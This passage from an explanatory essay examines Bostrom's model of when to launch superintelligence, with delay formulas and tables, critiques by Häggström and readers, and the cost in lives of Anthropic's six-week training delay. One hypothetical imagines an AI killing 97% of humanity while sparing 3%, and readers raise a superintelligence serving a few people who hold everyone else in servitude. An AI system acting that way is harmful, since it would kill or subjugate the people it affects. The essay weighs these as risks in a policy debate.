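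People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, giving an average remaining life of about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a probability x that it kills everyone, then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

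x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall from 97% to 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

The 97% figure is of limited use because it compares launching now with never launching, not with launching later. A patient who would accept a 50% risk rather than go without surgery should still wait a month for a surgeon who can cut the risk to 10%.

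### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm, p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. (A fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.) If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. With 40 and 1,400 years of remaining life, it gives the following delays.

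| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow but still useful. People have little reason to wait if research is very slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is very fast.

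Many readers will be alarmed that launching immediately is best when the risk is 50% and research is slow. In some cases where people wait, the risk is still large when they launch. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19% if it falls by 10% a year, or about 3% if it halves every year.

Part of this haste comes from the model giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. The real number is about 62 million, because most people are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon. Using the real death rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The acceptable risk would rise again as today's population aged.

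Discounting usually lengthens the best delay, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but hardly changes how bad it is to die soon. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, because people lose more by waiting.

Better lives after superintelligence would justify a shorter wait, but only up to a point, because people would also lose more if the launch went wrong. Even if those lives were infinitely better, launching at once would be best in this example only if the risk were already below about 34%.

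People may also value an extra decade more when they have 30 years left than when they have 1,300. Bostrom allows for this using estimates from health economics and finds that it moderately lengthens the best delay. His results still differ greatly from Growiec and Prettner's, largely because in his model AI could give centuries of life to people who have decades left, while in their main model it could give more consumption to people who already have plenty.

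### When to pause

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom also separates the time before developers can build one from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years of slower progress, after which further waiting would add little.

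He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and in some it is also worth speeding up beforehand to reach that productive stage sooner.

The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In one version of the model, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails most of its tests, so people soon learn to wait. But a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of its tests and one with a 10% risk passes 90%, so people can't tell the two apart from a few passes.

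A pause at the last moment would be hard to carry out, because the temptation to use the system would be greatest then. Bostrom most favours a pause by a leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up, though he acknowledges that any lead is now only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but he fears that it might become permanent or backfire in other ways.

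Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm of delaying AI. If death rates from ageing were going to fall by 90% within five years anyway, people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. Anyone who wants a long delay to AI therefore has a reason to support research on ageing.

### Why Bostrom's answer changed

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the basic 2026 model, if the risk is 10%, the same cut is worth a delay of about five and a half months.

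He hasn't withdrawn the earlier calculation. Nearly all of the difference comes from using a different moral standard. On the impersonal view, a delay makes a vast future start slightly later, and it doesn't matter which people live in it. On the person-affecting view, everyone who dies during the delay loses their whole share of that future, and the people who would have been born later don't count.

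In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that this choice of standard lets Bostrom promote haste while denying that he recommends it. Bostrom wrote that he was leaving the impersonal analysis for future work. Häggström blames him for publishing this part first, when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the rest is published.

Readers made similar complaints online. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the right one overall, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He added that several of his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that the delays in the table are not complete advice.

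### What people want

Häggström also objects that the paper counts how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. He suspects that an ordinary person, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks the effect roughly cancels out because young people also love their parents and grandparents. His argument covers only people who already exist. When readers pressed him on future generations, he answered that governments spend little on them and often leave them with debts. Low spending shows that people care more about themselves than about their descendants, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to having no descendants.

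Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer delay. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, this assumption lengthens the acceptable delay from about 9 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

An average can also hide who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of people killed. Another reader pointed out what follows if an AI killed 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be

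3% × 1,400 = 42 years,

which beats the present 40. Valuing later years less, at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, lowers the threshold only to about 93% if there is no discounting. Few people would accept either bargain, so a higher average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

Other readers worried that a few people might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model has no outcome worse than death, so it underestimates the danger if such a fate is at all likely.

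### The price of six weeks

The cost of a short delay is easier to calculate directly. Suppose a six-week delay postpones an end to all of today's deaths by six weeks. It costs

42 × 170,000 ≈ 7.1 million lives.

The lives lost to a six-week delay are about 0.09% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay therefore saves more present lives than it loses if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one in 1,150. A year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.76 points. On the impersonal view, delaying the whole future by six weeks required a reduction of only one in nine billion.

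The estimate probably overstates how much a delay must reduce the risk to be justified, because even a superintelligence might not prevent every death. If it prevented half of them, the delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.04 points. The estimate also treats a death at 90 as being as bad as a death at nine, which makes sense if the 90-year-old would otherwise become young again. But if AI gave the people it saved only ten more years each, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, lowering the risk by about 0.02 points would be enough to justify the delay.

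The calculation also leaves out the possibility that superintelligence would prevent wars and pandemics, not only ordinary deaths, which would make delay more harmful. On the other hand, it assumes that the launch will succeed if humanity survives, and it gives no weight to future generations.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice for the world than the one in this example. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the move from November to January and that the delay would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. But delaying one company's training run by six weeks can delay AI as a whole by much less. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

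If it postponed an end to all deaths by the same two to three days, between 340,000 and 510,000 more people would die. A cut in extinction risk of about one in 20,000 would offset those deaths. The short postponement also limits the benefit, because governments and other companies get hardly any extra time to prepare, so most of the benefit must come from what Anthropic's own staff do with the six weeks.

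It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. It also says that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October and had kept releasing products.

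Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless, so the rise may not show that investors saw little cost.

Tech Trenches reports that Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If such a rule postponed an end to all deaths by that long, 10 to 15 million more people would die. To save as many present lives, the rule would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.12 to 0.19 percentage points. That is less than a fiftieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, but for someone who puts it at 0.1%, even eliminating the risk wouldn't save enough present lives.

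### Who bears the cost

A delay that is good for people on average can be bad for many of them. In Bostrom's basic formula, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, while someone with ten years left should want to wait only about four months. He argues that poor people and people in bad health also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain.

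Many people think policy should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick will die soonest without one. He rejects the reply that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, so policy should favour the young and a longer delay. Old age, he argues, would be much more attractive if people could be healthy again and their friends were still alive.

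Surgery also normally requires the patient's agreement, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

Neither the people endangered by a launch nor those who die during a pause have consented to it. But in common morality, exposing people to a new danger is harder to justify than failing to provide them with a cure, so the lack of consent seems to be a stronger objection to a launch than to a delay. This difference shrinks as the delay grows. A government that blocked a safe and effective treatment for decades could hardly claim that it had merely failed to help the patients who were dying.

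### Can the future demand everything?

Someone who counts future people in full has a harder time saying where sacrifice should stop. A 2021 essay on Ord's book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books assumes a constant extinction risk of one in six per century, which gives an expected future of about six centuries. Halving the risk permanently adds six centuries, halving it again adds 12, and halving it once more adds 24. Each step is worth more than the last, so people should keep paying even as safety gets more expensive, and the essay concludes that only bankruptcy would stop the spending.

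That conclusion depends on permanent reductions in risk. In Thorstad's simple model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century of human existence if later risks stay the same, which puts a firm limit on what the present generation should sacrifice. The limit becomes very high if surviving this century would make humanity safe. A bankrupt society would be bad at protecting itself, so even someone who cared only about the distant future wouldn't spend everything. But that practical limit might still leave people alive today with very little.

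The essay draws a less demanding reason to protect humanity from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. If people knew that humanity would die out soon after their own deaths, much of what they do would seem pointless, including searching for a cure for cancer or building fairer institutions. Their lives can therefore have the meaning they hope for only if humanity continues. This reason weakens the further off extinction is, since few people would give up their work because humanity will end in a billion years.

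On this view, the present generation should sacrifice enough to give its own projects a good chance of mattering, and later generations can take over from there. This doesn't determine an exact amount, but it supports spending heavily to reduce a 10% extinction risk this century to 1%. It gives people little reason to impoverish themselves to reduce a risk from one in a million to one in two million.

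The world could spend far more on safety without coming close to bankruptcy. According to the essay, it was spending less than 0.001% of its output on protection against self-destruction, which was less than a hundredth of what it spent on ice cream.
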